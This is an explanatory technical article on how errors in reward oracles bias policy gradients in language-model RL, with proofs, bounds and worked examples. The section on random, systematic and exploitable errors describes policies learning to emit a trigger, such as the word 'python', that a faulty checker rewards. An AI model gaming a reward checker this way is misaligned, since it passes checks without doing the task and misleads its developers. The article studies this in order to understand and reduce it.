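# Bias in policy gradients from imperfect reward oracles

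## What is a policy gradient, and what counts as an error in the reward?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an action, a scoring procedure gives that action a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward actions more likely. A policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the system's parameters raises its average reward fastest. Policy-gradient methods estimate this direction from samples and adjust the parameters along it. Developers of language models use these methods heavily for mathematics, programming and other tasks whose results a computer can check, a practice called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

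The checks can be wrong. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of such mistakes. The policy gradient is an average of directions weighted by rewards, so a wrong reward gives a direction the wrong weight. How much this matters depends on how often the reward is wrong, and for which actions.

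### The policy-gradient identity

A policy assigns a probability to every action open to the system. For a language model the action is usually a complete answer y to a question, and π(y) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, writes exactly that answer. (One can equally treat each token, i.e. each word or fragment of a word, as an action. The log-probability of the answer is then the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.) If answer y earns reward r(y), the expected reward is the average over all possible answers, each weighted by its probability:

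V(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y)

The parameters enter this sum only through π, since a given answer earns the same reward whatever model wrote it. The gradient therefore acts on π alone, and the rule ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y) turns the result back into an average:

∇V(θ) = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

This is the policy-gradient identity. The term ∇log π(y) is the score function, which points in the direction that makes answer y more probable. Because the last expression is an average over the policy's own answers, a trainer can estimate it by sampling some answers, multiplying each score function by the reward and taking the mean. The trainer doesn't need to differentiate the reward or know how it is computed, so a suite of software tests can serve as the reward. But the formula also doesn't check whether r(y) is correct, so errors in the reward enter the gradient estimate.

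The method is older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a class of algorithms called REINFORCE and showed that their adjustments lie along the gradient of expected reward. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave the policy its own parameters, separate from any estimate of each situation's value, and updated them along the same gradient.

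To illustrate the identity, suppose a policy has only two possible answers and gives the right one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is its only parameter. The score function is then 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the gradient is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the policy is right half the time.

### Baselines, advantages and group scoring

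Trainers rarely use the raw reward. They first subtract a baseline c, a number that does not depend on which answer the policy happened to sample. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities always sum to 1:

E[ c ∇log π(y) ] = c Σ ∇π(y) = c ∇ Σ π(y) = c ∇1 = 0

The baseline can change how much the gradient estimates vary from sample to sample. In the two-answer example at p = 0.5, the raw reward gives an estimate of 0.5 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 makes the estimate exactly 0.25 in both cases, so a single sample gives the correct gradient. In real problems some variation remains, but the usual baseline follows the same idea. It is the average reward the policy can expect from its current position, and the advantage is the reward minus this baseline. An answer with a positive advantage did better than the policy does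 on average, and training makes it more likely.

The expected reward is unknown, and estimating it can be expensive. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, trains a second network for the purpose, typically of about the same size as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question (64 of them in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments), and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

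advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two answers out of eight earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per question than other methods, since the advantage carries information only about how an answer compares with its peers. (The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy, and penalises drift away from a reference model.)

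The group mean includes the reward of the answer being compared with it, so it is not independent of that answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this is harmless. In a group of K answers, the difference between an answer's reward and the group mean is (K − 1)/K times the difference between that reward and the mean reward of the other answers, and the learning rate absorbs this constant factor.

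Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that still subtracts the mean reward but drops two divisions. The first, by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, gives extra weight to questions that the model answers almost always or almost never correctly, because the rewards in those groups barely vary. The second, by each answer's length, reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers and so favours them over short ones. A small Qwen model trained on competition mathematics gave substantially shorter incorrect answers with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO. Both distortions arise even with a perfect reward, so they are separate from the effect of reward errors, although they can interact with it.

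If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the rewards are correct, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. If the checker accepts one of the eight by mistake, that answer receives an advantage of +2.65 under GRPO, and each of the other seven receives −0.38. Under Dr. GRPO, the advantages are +0.875 and −0.125. A single wrong reward thus changes the advantage of every answer in the group, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation triples the change.

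### The reward oracle and its error rates

A reward oracle is whatever supplies the reward during training, such as a program, a test suite, a solver, a model or a person. The term here includes sources that make errors, though many papers reserve "oracle" for an error-free source and call a fallible one a "verifier". The true reward is the one the designer intends, and an error is a difference between the oracle's reward and the true reward. Gupta and Joshi observe that what the designer intends is itself a choice. Rewarding a lucky guess is an error if the aim is valid reasoning, but not if the aim is a correct final answer.

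Where the reward is simply 1 or 0, an oracle can be wrong in two ways:

- The false-positive rate, a, is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer.
- The false-negative rate, b, is the probability that it rejects a right one.

A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one an average of a. The gap between them is J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect oracle, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under group scoring, the difference between the expected advantage of a right answer and that of a wrong one is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dr. GRPO omits that division, so the difference is J, up to a constant factor for group size. The false-positive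 rate also raises the reward of every answer by the same amount on average, but the baseline subtracts this.

### Bias and variance

A gradient estimate can be wrong because of variance or bias. Variance is how much the estimates scatter from one batch of samples to the next, and it shrinks as the batch grows. Bias is a shift in the value around which the estimates scatter, so more samples only give a more precise estimate of the shifted value. The gradient bias due to an imperfect oracle is the expected gradient under the oracle's reward minus the gradient under the true reward.

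Reward errors can produce bias or variance in the gradient estimate. If a sensor adds noise to a numerical reward, and the noise averages zero for every action, the expected gradient does not change and only the variance grows. When the reward can only be 1 or 0, errors cannot average to zero in this way, because the oracle can only under-reward a right answer and over-reward a wrong one.

The two-answer example shows both effects. Let p = 0.5, a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, with the baseline of 0.5. Under the true reward, every sample gives 0.25. Under the oracle's reward, a sample gives +0.25 when the verdict is correct and −0.25 when it is not, so single-sample estimates have a standard deviation of 0.165. Their mean is 0.1875 instead of 0.25, a gradient bias of −0.0625. A batch of 100 answers reduces the standard deviation to about 0.017 and a batch of 10,000 to about 0.002, but the bias is the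 same at any batch size. Here it shortens the step without reversing it. With more than two possible answers, a bias can also turn the step towards particular wrong ones.

### The disagreement rate depends on the policy

The rates a and b each describe one class of answers, wrong or right. The disagreement rate, ε, is the share of all the actions sampled from the current policy on which the oracle and the true reward differ. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, define it in this way because the policy gradient is itself an average over the policy's samples, and ε is the quantity that sets their upper bound on the gradient bias. If a share s of the answers is right, then

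ε = a(1 − s) + b s

This number changes as the policy improves, even if the oracle doesn't. The table uses the same oracle as before, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, so J is 0.75 in every row.

| Share of answers that are right | False positives per 100 answers | False negatives per 100 answers | Disagreement rate ε | Average reward from the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 2 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
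| 50% | 2.5 | 10 | 0.125 | 0.425 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 18 | 0.185 | 0.725 |

The disagreement rate nearly triples between the first row and the last because the oracle is worse at recognising right answers than wrong ones, and by the last row the policy produces mostly right answers. If the oracle's two error rates were swapped, the disagreement rate would fall instead. The last column shows that the training reward is also an unreliable measure of accuracy, since it overstates the weak policy's accuracy (12.5% against a true 10%) and understates the strong policy's (72.5% against 90%).

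An error rate measured on a fixed test set may therefore differ from the error rate in training. A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers would give an ε of 0.125 for this oracle, which is too high for the policy at the start of training and too low at the end. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

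### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

So far a and b have stayed fixed, which is realistic only for random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on anything else about the question or the answer. For example, a grader who presses the wrong button once in every twenty answers, whatever the answer looks like, makes random errors. The policy cannot learn to cause or avoid these errors, and the two rates stay constant throughout training.

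A systematic error depends on some further property of the question or the answer. One oracle that Egashira and colleagues built rejected correct answers that contained "\[", the typesetting code that opens a displayed formula. The policy can change this oracle's error rate by changing how often it writes "\[". A more extreme oracle rejected every answer in English. Its false-negative rate began close to 1 and fell quickly as the models learned to write text that a language detector did not classify as English.

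An exploitable error is a systematic false positive whose trigger the policy produces often enough for training to reinforce it. Another of their oracles accepts any answer containing the word "python", right or wrong. Whether such a defect is exploitable depends as much on the policy as on the oracle, since a model that never writes the word never receives the undeserved reward.

The error rates alone do not distinguish these cases. Suppose two oracles never reject a right answer. The first accepts each wrong answer with probability 0.05. The second accepts only wrong answers that contain a certain word, and accepts all of those, which are currently 5% of the policy's wrong answers. On the current policy, both oracles have a = 0.05, J = 0.95 and the same disagreement rate. Under the first, every wrong answer has an expected reward of 0.05, so the reward does not favor any of them over the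 others. Under the second, a wrong answer with the word gets the same reward as a right answer and a wrong answer without it gets none, so the gradient pushes the policy towards using the word. If more of the wrong answers then contain the word, the second oracle's false-positive rate rises, while the first's stays at 0.05.

### Outcome rewards and per-step rewards

Many tasks take more than one action. An outcome reward scores the whole episode once, at the end, while a per-step reward scores each intermediate action. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, an outcome reward is 1 if the player solves the puzzle and 0 otherwise. The per-step oracle of Yuan and colleagues searches for the shortest solution from the current position. It gives +1 to a move that begins a shortest solution, 0 to any other legal move, and −1 to an illegal move.

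The choice affects which actions get the wrong credit when a reward is mistaken. A mistaken outcome reward gives the wrong credit to every action in the episode. The Sokoban scheme uses only the immediate reward for each move, so a mistaken reward distorts the credit for that move alone. *DeepSeekMath* also tried per-step rewards, but it computes each token's advantage as the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps still to come, so a reward error late in a solution affects the credit for all the reasoning before it.

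Per-step rewards also make the true reward harder to define. The search oracle gives a reward of 0 to a Sokoban move that leads to a solution by a longer route. That reward is correct if the designer wants the shortest solution, but it is a false negative if any solution is acceptable.

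## Why is the gradient bias at most proportional to the error rate?

The policy gradient is a reward-weighted average of score functions, so if few of the rewards are wrong and no score function is very long, the errors can change the gradient only slightly. Yuan and colleagues prove in an appendix that the length of the gradient bias is at most Gε, where ε is the disagreement rate and G is a bound on the length of the score function. Halving the disagreement rate therefore halves this upper bound on the bias.

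### The bound and its proof

In state x, such as a question or a position in a puzzle, the policy takes action y with probability π(y|x). The true reward r and the oracle's reward r̂ are each 1 or 0. Let g be the gradient under the true reward, ĝ the gradient under the oracle's reward, and E the average over states and the actions the current policy samples in them. The proof has five steps.

1. The policy-gradient identity holds for any reward that doesn't depend on the parameters, so it holds for both: g = E[ r ∇log π ] and ĝ = E[ r̂ ∇log π ].
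2. Both averages run over the same states and actions, so subtracting one from the other gives ĝ − g = E[ (r̂ − r) ∇log π ].
3. The length of an average vector is never more than the average of the lengths, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel (a case of Jensen's inequality). Hence ‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ E[ |r̂ − r| · ‖∇log π‖ ].
4. No score function is longer than G, so the right-hand side is at most G · E[ |r̂ − r| ].
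5. The difference |r̂ − r| is 1 where the two rewards disagree and 0 where they agree. Its average is the disagreement rate, so ‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ Gε.

No step requires the errors to be random. The bound covers systematic and exploitable errors too, and the price of this generality is that the actual bias is often much smaller. Yuan and colleagues caution that they have proved an upper bound, and that they do not claim that the bias or the final performance varies linearly with the error rate. (In their own Sokoban test, flipping 40% of the labels did no more damage than flipping 20%.)

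### What the proof assumes

The score function must have bounded length, which is a common assumption in policy gradient theory. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) makes the same assumption and also calls the bound G. The assumption suits softmax policies, which compute a number called a logit for each action and turn the logits into probabilities. If each action has its own freely adjustable logit, the score function is never longer than √2. A Gaussian policy instead draws a continuous action, such as the force on a robot's joint, from a bell curve. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) notes that softmax policies satisfy the assumption if the gradients of their logits are suitably bounded, and that Gaussian policies generally violate it.

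A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many answers, so a finite G exists for any one setting of its parameters. But G depends on the answer whose score function has the largest norm, and the model may almost never write that answer. G can also grow with the length of the answer, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. For a large model, Gε is therefore more useful for showing that the bias is at most proportional to the error rate than for calculating a numerical bound.

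The proof also holds the distribution of states fixed. In Yuan and colleagues' training method, the model proposes four actions in each state, the oracle scores them, and the trainer carries out an action with the highest score. An oracle error can therefore change the next state as well as the reward for the current action. The bound doesn't account for this change in state, or for how changes to the policy affect the states it reaches later.

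Lastly, the bound applies to the plain policy gradient, without clipping, normalisation or masking. Each of these can interact with a reward error:

- Clipping, which PPO uses, stops an answer from contributing once its probability has moved by a set amount in the direction that its advantage favours (the limit was 20% in these experiments). A reward error can reverse the sign of the advantage, and so change which answers the algorithm clips.
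- Normalisation in GRPO uses a standard deviation that the errors themselves alter, so the simple subtraction in step 2 no longer works.
- Masking removes groups in which all rewards are equal, and a single false positive can bring such a group back into the update.

Subtracting the group mean only rescales both expected gradients by the same constant, so the bound also holds for Dr. GRPO as long as no clipping occurs.

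### A two-action example

For example, a policy with one logit might choose between two answers and give the right one with probability 0.2. The score function is +0.8 for the right answer and −0.2 for the wrong one, so G = 0.8. The oracle makes each kind of error with probability 0.1 (a = b = 0.1), so the disagreement rate is 0.1.

The true gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The oracle rewards a right answer in 18% of samples and a wrong answer in 8%, so the measured gradient is 0.18 × 0.8 − 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.128. The bias is −0.032, and the bound on its magnitude is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The table shows where the difference comes from.

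| Answer and verdict | Share of samples | Reward error | Score function | Contribution to the bias | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 0.18 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, rejected | 0.02 | −1 | +0.8 | −0.016 | 0.016 |
| Wrong, accepted | 0.08 | +1 | −0.2 | −0.016 | 0.064 |
| Wrong, rejected | 0.72 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | | −0.032 | 0.080 |

Step 3 of the proof is exact here because rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one push the gradient in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel. The whole gap comes from step 4, which treats every score function as having the maximum length of 0.8. The right answer's score function does have that length, but the wrong answer's is only a quarter as long, and most of the errors are on the wrong answer.

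Even this loose bound is informative. The bias cannot exceed 0.08, and the true gradient is 0.16, so the measured gradient must have the correct sign. (The measured gradient is in fact 0.8 times the true one, and 0.8 is J for this oracle.)

### When the bound is tight

Yuan and colleagues remark that their bound is tight up to constants. The bias can reach Gε if the errors fall on actions whose score functions have length G and point in the same direction.

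The two-action policy shows how much the bias depends on which answers the oracle misjudges. Suppose the oracle rejects 20% of right answers and makes no other mistakes. The disagreement rate is 0.04, and the bound and the length of the bias are both 0.032, so the bound is exact. Now suppose the oracle accepts 20% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. The disagreement rate rises to 0.16 and the bound to 0.128, but the bias is still 0.032. An error on an answer that the policy rarely gives adds more bias than an error on its usual answer, because the rare answer has the longer score function.

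This also makes the bound very loose for a policy that is nearly always right. If the policy gives the right answer with probability 0.99 and the oracle rejects 20% of right answers, the bound is 0.196 but the bias is only about 0.002. The true gradient is also small, at 0.0099, so the oracle still removes a fifth of it. We therefore have to compare the bias with the true gradient to judge whether it matters.

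With many parameters, step 3 can also be loose. Suppose the errors are spread evenly over n answers whose score functions all have length G and are at right angles to one another. The bias then has length Gε/√n, which is a tenth of the bound when n = 100. Errors on answers that share a feature, such as a particular phrase, may cancel much less, because their score functions can have a common component that makes the phrase more likely.

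### Graded rewards

Only step 5 uses the fact that rewards are 0 or 1. For rewards on any other scale, the proof can stop at step 4:

‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ G · E[ |r̂ − r| ]

For general rewards, the bound uses the mean absolute reward error instead of the disagreement rate. The two are equal when rewards are 0 or 1. In the Sokoban scheme, a move can earn +1, 0 or −1, so an oracle that mistakes an illegal move for the best one makes an error of 2, which counts twice as much as mistaking it for a move that earns 0.

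The size of reward errors matters as well as their frequency, as an experiment by Zhang, Chen and colleagues illustrates in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021). They trained simulated robots with trust region policy optimisation, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. In each corrupted run, they altered 1% of the episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by a constant. With a constant of 1, 2 or 4, a simulated humanoid learned about as well as it did without corruption. With a constant of 64, training failed in all six environments. With a constant of 100, a simulated cheetah that was meant to run forwards learned to run backwards. If the corrupted episodes are otherwise typical, the mean absolute reward error is about 5% of the average size of the reward with a constant of 4, and about 65% with a constant of 64.

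The graded bound can greatly overestimate the gradient bias when the oracle is noisy. For example, a sensor whose noise averages zero for every action has a positive mean absolute error but causes no gradient bias. Averaging the oracle's reward for each action over the noise before taking the absolute error gives a tighter bound. The two bounds are equal when rewards are 0 or 1, because all errors on a given action then have the same sign.

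### Policies with unbounded score functions

The score function of a Gaussian policy grows with the distance between the sampled action and the mean action, so no finite G bounds its length. However, it is rarely very long, and its mean squared length is finite. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) shows that the mean squared length is at most φ²/σ² for a Gaussian policy with standard deviation σ and input features of length at most φ.

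A finite mean square is enough for a weaker bound. Let c² be the mean squared length of the score function. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Applied after step 3, it gives

‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ √E[ (r̂ − r)² ] · √E[ ‖∇log π‖² ] = c√ε

The last equality holds because (r̂ − r)² is also 1 where the rewards disagree and 0 elsewhere. When ε is small, √ε is much larger than ε. It also shrinks more slowly, so cutting the error rate to a hundredth cuts this bound only to a tenth. Paczolay and colleagues limit the variance of the ordinary policy-gradient estimate by assuming only that the score function has a bounded mean square, but their faster algorithm requires a uniform bound on the score function.

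Suppose a Gaussian policy has σ = φ = 1 and the oracle's only error is to wrongly accept the highest 1% of actions. The bias is about 0.027, or 2.7 times the error rate, which is well below the bound of 0.1. If the oracle wrongly accepts only the highest 0.01%, the bias is about 0.0004, or 4.0 times the error rate, and the bound is 0.01. The bias therefore shrinks a little more slowly than the error rate, but much faster than its square root.

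For other policies, the bias does scale as the square root of the error rate ε. Suppose a policy with one parameter θ gives the right answer with probability p = sin²θ. The mean squared length of its score function is 4 for every θ, although the score function of the right answer becomes arbitrarily long as p approaches 0. An oracle that rejects every answer has an error rate of ε = p and a bias of length 2√(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.01 the bias is 0.199, which is about twenty times the error rate and almost equal to the square-root bound of 0.2. So no bound proportional to ε can hold for all policies if we assume only that the score function has a finite mean squared length.

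If a policy satisfies both conditions, we can use the smaller bound. In the two-action example, c is 0.4, so the square-root bound is 0.126, while the linear bound is 0.08. The square-root bound is smaller when the disagreement rate exceeds (c/G)², which is 0.25 in this example.

### The bias as a covariance

Both bounds discard the sign and direction of each error. An exact expression keeps them. Write e = r̂ − r for the reward error and ē for its average over the policy's actions in a given state. Subtracting ē from every error leaves the bias unchanged, just as a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

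ĝ − g = E[ e ∇log π ] = E[ (e − ē) ∇log π ]

The last expression is the covariance between the reward error and the score function, calculated within each state and averaged over states. It is large when the oracle over-rewards actions whose score functions point in one direction of parameter space and under-rewards those whose score functions point in the opposite direction.

A constant error has no covariance with anything, so it causes no bias. If a judge adds 0.1 to the score of every essay, the gradient stays the same. The constant can differ between questions, as long as it is the same for every answer to a given question. Suppose the test suite for one question has lost its tests and passes every program, and the policy writes only wrong programs for that question. The disagreement rate on the question is 1 and the linear bound is G, but the bias is zero because every program's reward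 is wrong by the same amount.

Centring the error before taking absolute values gives a better bound in such cases. If an oracle makes only false positives on a question, the bias from that question is at most G times the smaller of ε and 1 − ε. An oracle that is wrong about 90% of the answers then has the same worst-case bias as one that is wrong about 10% of them. In a related proof for softmax policies with linear logits, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) centres the features of the answers and uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound how fast the expected reward can change as the parameters move.

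The covariance also explains why oracles with equal error rates can cause very different biases. The table compares three defective oracles, each with a disagreement rate of 0.1, on a policy that gives the right answer with probability 0.5, wrong answer A with probability 0.1 and wrong answer B with probability 0.4. The policy has a separate logit for each answer. The middle columns give the gradient for each logit, where a positive number means training makes that answer more likely.

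| Oracle's defect | Right answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Length of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.25 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Rejects the right answer one time in five | +0.20 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.065 |
| Accepts any wrong answer one time in five | +0.20 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.065 |
| Always accepts A | +0.20 | +0.04 | −0.24 | 0.110 |

The two oracles with random errors shorten the gradient by a fifth and leave its direction unchanged. With the oracle that always accepts A, training raises the logit of a wrong answer. The linear bound is 0.110 for all three, since G is 1.10 for this policy. The bias equals this bound for the oracle that always accepts A, because all its errors fall on the rarest answer, whose score function has the largest norm. This agrees with the main finding of Gupta and Joshi's survey, that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

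### Earlier bounds of the same form

Similar bounds existed before researchers trained language models with verifiable rewards. Zhang and colleagues studied an adversary who can corrupt both the rewards and the states that follow each action in a share ε of the training episodes. If the corrupted rewards stay between 0 and 1, a variant called the natural policy gradient still finds a policy whose expected return is within order √ε of the best possible. The square root also comes from a mean square here, because the algorithm estimates the value of each action by regression. Corruption adds a mean squared error proportional to ε, and the loss in performance depends on the square root of that error. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than order ε. Both results concern the final policy's performance, not the gradient bias.

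A closer predecessor is a lemma in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zou, 2022). Wang and Zou wanted a policy that performs well even if, with probability R at each step, the environment moves to the worst possible state. Their algorithm calculates the gradient from estimates of the total future cost after each action. If no estimate is wrong by more than η, the gradient bias is at most of order η + ση·e^(ση), where σ sets how closely a smooth function approximates the worst case. This bound is roughly linear for small errors but grows exponentially for large ones.

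The exponential term disappears in ordinary reinforcement learning, where R = 0. The bound is then exactly linear:

‖bias‖ ≤ |A| η / (1 − γ)

Here |A| is the number of actions, which takes the place of G. The discount factor γ is the weight of the next step's cost relative to the current one. The bound uses the largest value error η instead of the average reward error, so one badly estimated action is enough to make it large. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the average length of an episode that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, so the bound is larger on longer tasks for the same value error.

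## How does the bias grow over many steps?

The bound Gε covers a single action, or an average over actions. In an episode of H steps, the constant in front of ε also depends on how many actions training credits with each reward. It can range from G to about GH²/2.

### The horizon factor

Suppose the oracle gives a reward of 0 or 1 at each of H steps and disagrees with the true reward at rate ε at every step. G now limits the length of the score function for one action. Four ways of assigning credit give four bounds:

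- **Average over steps.** Each action gets only its own reward, and the trainer averages over the H steps. Each step adds at most Gε/H to the bias, so the total is at most Gε.
- **Sum with immediate credit.** Each action still gets only its own reward, but the trainer adds the steps up. The bound is GHε.
- **Credit for all later rewards.** Each action gets its own reward and every reward after it. The reward at step k then affects k actions, and the bound is Gε(1 + 2 + … + H) = GεH(H + 1)/2.
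- **Discounted later rewards.** Every step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ. If episodes have no step limit, the delays contribute a factor of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The objective discounts each step's own contribution in the same way, so the bound is Gε/(1 − γ)².

The table works these out for ε = 0.05 and G = 1.

| How training assigns credit | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
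| Average over 20 steps | Gε | 0.05 |
| Sum over 20 steps, immediate credit | GHε | 1.0 |
| Sum over 20 steps, all later rewards | GεH(H + 1)/2 | 10.5 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.95, no step limit | Gε/(1 − γ)² | 20 |

All four bounds are linear in ε, so halving the error rate halves each of them. Only the constant multiplying ε grows with the number of steps. The true gradient can grow too, so a larger constant doesn't by itself mean more damage. For instance, replacing the average with a sum multiplies both the true gradient and the bias by H, and a smaller learning rate cancels the change.

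If each action gets credit for its own reward and all later ones, the bound on the bias also depends on when the errors occur. Suppose exactly one reward in each 20-step episode is wrong. The bound is 1 if the wrong reward is always the first, because only the first action gets credit for it, and 20 if it is always the last, because all 20 actions do. If each action gets credit only for its immediate reward, the bound is 1 in both cases.

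The actual bias may be far below these values. A later error biases the credit of an earlier action only if that action changes the average error later on. If the average error at step 15 is the same whatever the model did at step 3, the undeserved credit for step 3 cancels over many episodes and adds only variance. It doesn't cancel if the action at step 3 leads to states that the oracle misjudges. For example, an agent that opens a file in a format its checker misreads gets wrong rewards from then on, and training attributes all of them to opening the file.

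The factor of H² is also larger than necessary for long episodes. Each action's score function has mean zero given what came before, so the sum of k of them has a root mean square length of at most G√k. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument then gives the bound G√ε(√1 + √2 + … + √H), which grows only as H^1.5. At ε = 0.05 and G = 1, this bound is larger than the one linear in ε for 20 steps (13.8 against 10.5) but smaller for 200 steps (423 against 1,005).

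### The choice of discount factor

A lower discount factor limits how far a reward error can spread. The constant 1/(1 − γ)² falls from 10,000 at γ = 0.99 to 100 at γ = 0.9. However, lowering γ also changes the goal of training, because distant rewards count for less.

Discounting introduces its own bias, even with perfect rewards. In the policy-gradient theorem of Sutton and colleagues, a state reached at step t has weight γ^t. Common implementations sample uniformly from a buffer of all visited states, which gives every step the same weight, as Wang, He and Duan (2025) explain in *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch*. At γ = 0.95, the hundredth step therefore counts as much as the first, when its relative weight should be 0.006.

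Wang and colleagues prove that this mismatch disappears as γ approaches 1, and they note that practitioners usually choose 0.99 or 0.995. Raising γ therefore shrinks the bias from wrong state weights but loosens the bound on the bias from wrong rewards. Correcting the weights also has a drawback, because late steps then contribute almost nothing to the update. In some earlier experiments Wang and colleagues review, the corrected algorithms did worse than the uncorrected ones.

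### Errors in a learned value estimate

Many methods train a second model, called a critic, to estimate the total reward that follows an action, and use this estimate as the action's credit. Let Q be the true expected total and Q̂ the critic's estimate. The proof of the linear bound still works with Q̂ − Q in place of the reward error, so the bias, averaged over states, is at most G · E[ |Q̂ − Q| ].

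A critic that learns from a faulty oracle also learns the oracle's errors. If the disagreement rate is ε at every later step, the critic's target can be wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ). Summing over the discounted steps gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the bound above.

The critic also makes errors, and sampling more actions doesn't remove them. In *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods*, Petit, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2019) split a bound on the gradient's mean squared error into two parts. One part shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of actions sampled in each state. The other is G² times the critic's mean squared error and doesn't change with that number. They tested this on a simulated pendulum, using 1,000 extra episodes to estimate the true gradient. As they raised the number of sampled actions from 1 to 512, the measured error fell as predicted but levelled off above zero.

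A critic's errors can also become systematic during training. Even if its estimates are initially too high as often as too low, the policy shifts towards actions that the critic overrates, so the estimates for the actions the policy takes end up too high. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) proves this for deterministic policies under certain conditions and finds such overestimation in simulated robot tasks.

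There is one case in which an inaccurate critic adds no bias at all. Sutton and colleagues consider a critic f with parameters w that satisfies two conditions:

1. The critic has compatible features, meaning that its gradient with respect to w equals the policy's score function: ∇_w f = ∇log π.
2. Its least-squares fit to Q has converged, so that E[ (Q − f) ∇_w f ] = 0.

Substituting the first condition into the second gives E[ (Q − f) ∇log π ] = 0. The left-hand side is the negative of the gradient bias, so the bias is zero. The critic may still be wrong about every action, but its errors are uncorrelated with the score function.

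For example, suppose a policy has three equally likely actions with score functions +1, 0 and −1 and true values 1, 1 and 0. The true gradient is 1/3. A compatible critic must assign the values w, 0 and −w, and the best fit is w = 0.5. Its estimates of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 are all wrong, but they give the same gradient, (0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 1/3.

Compatibility protects against bias from the critic's limited flexibility, but not against bias from a faulty oracle. If the oracle wrongly gives the third action a value of 1, the gradient computed from its rewards is zero. The best fit is w = 0, so the compatible critic reproduces the oracle's bias exactly. Petit and colleagues also call the condition stringent because it is hard to satisfy with nonlinear critics.

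### When the oracle steers the episode

Every bound so far assumes a fixed distribution of states. In the training method of Yuan and colleagues, the oracle influences that distribution, because the trainer carries out whichever of the model's four proposed actions the oracle scores highest, breaking ties at random. All four actions contribute to the update, after the trainer subtracts their mean reward from each reward and rescales the results across the batch.

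The method gives only immediate credit, so any planning ahead comes from the oracle, such as the shortest-solution search in Sokoban. In Sudoku, the oracle knows the solution and prefers to fill the most constrained cells, and in Minesweeper it calculates the probability that each cell hides a mine. A model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, trained on each game separately with these results:

| Share of games solved | Untrained | GRPO with outcome rewards | Per-step rewards from the oracle |
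|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2% | 12.2% | 28.4% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 29.0% | 80.6% |
| Minesweeper | 0.2% | 4.2% | 32.6% |

(The methods generated equal numbers of responses for the first move of each game, but Yuan and colleagues did not match the total computation.)

Part of the gain may come from the steering. Suppose 30% of the moves the model proposes begin a shortest solution. At least one of four proposals then does so 76% of the time, and with a perfect oracle the trainer carries out such a move. The model therefore trains on positions it would seldom reach alone. On Sokoban, a version of the method without groups of four solved 22.6% of puzzles. That result doesn't isolate the effect of steering, because the comparison within groups changed too.

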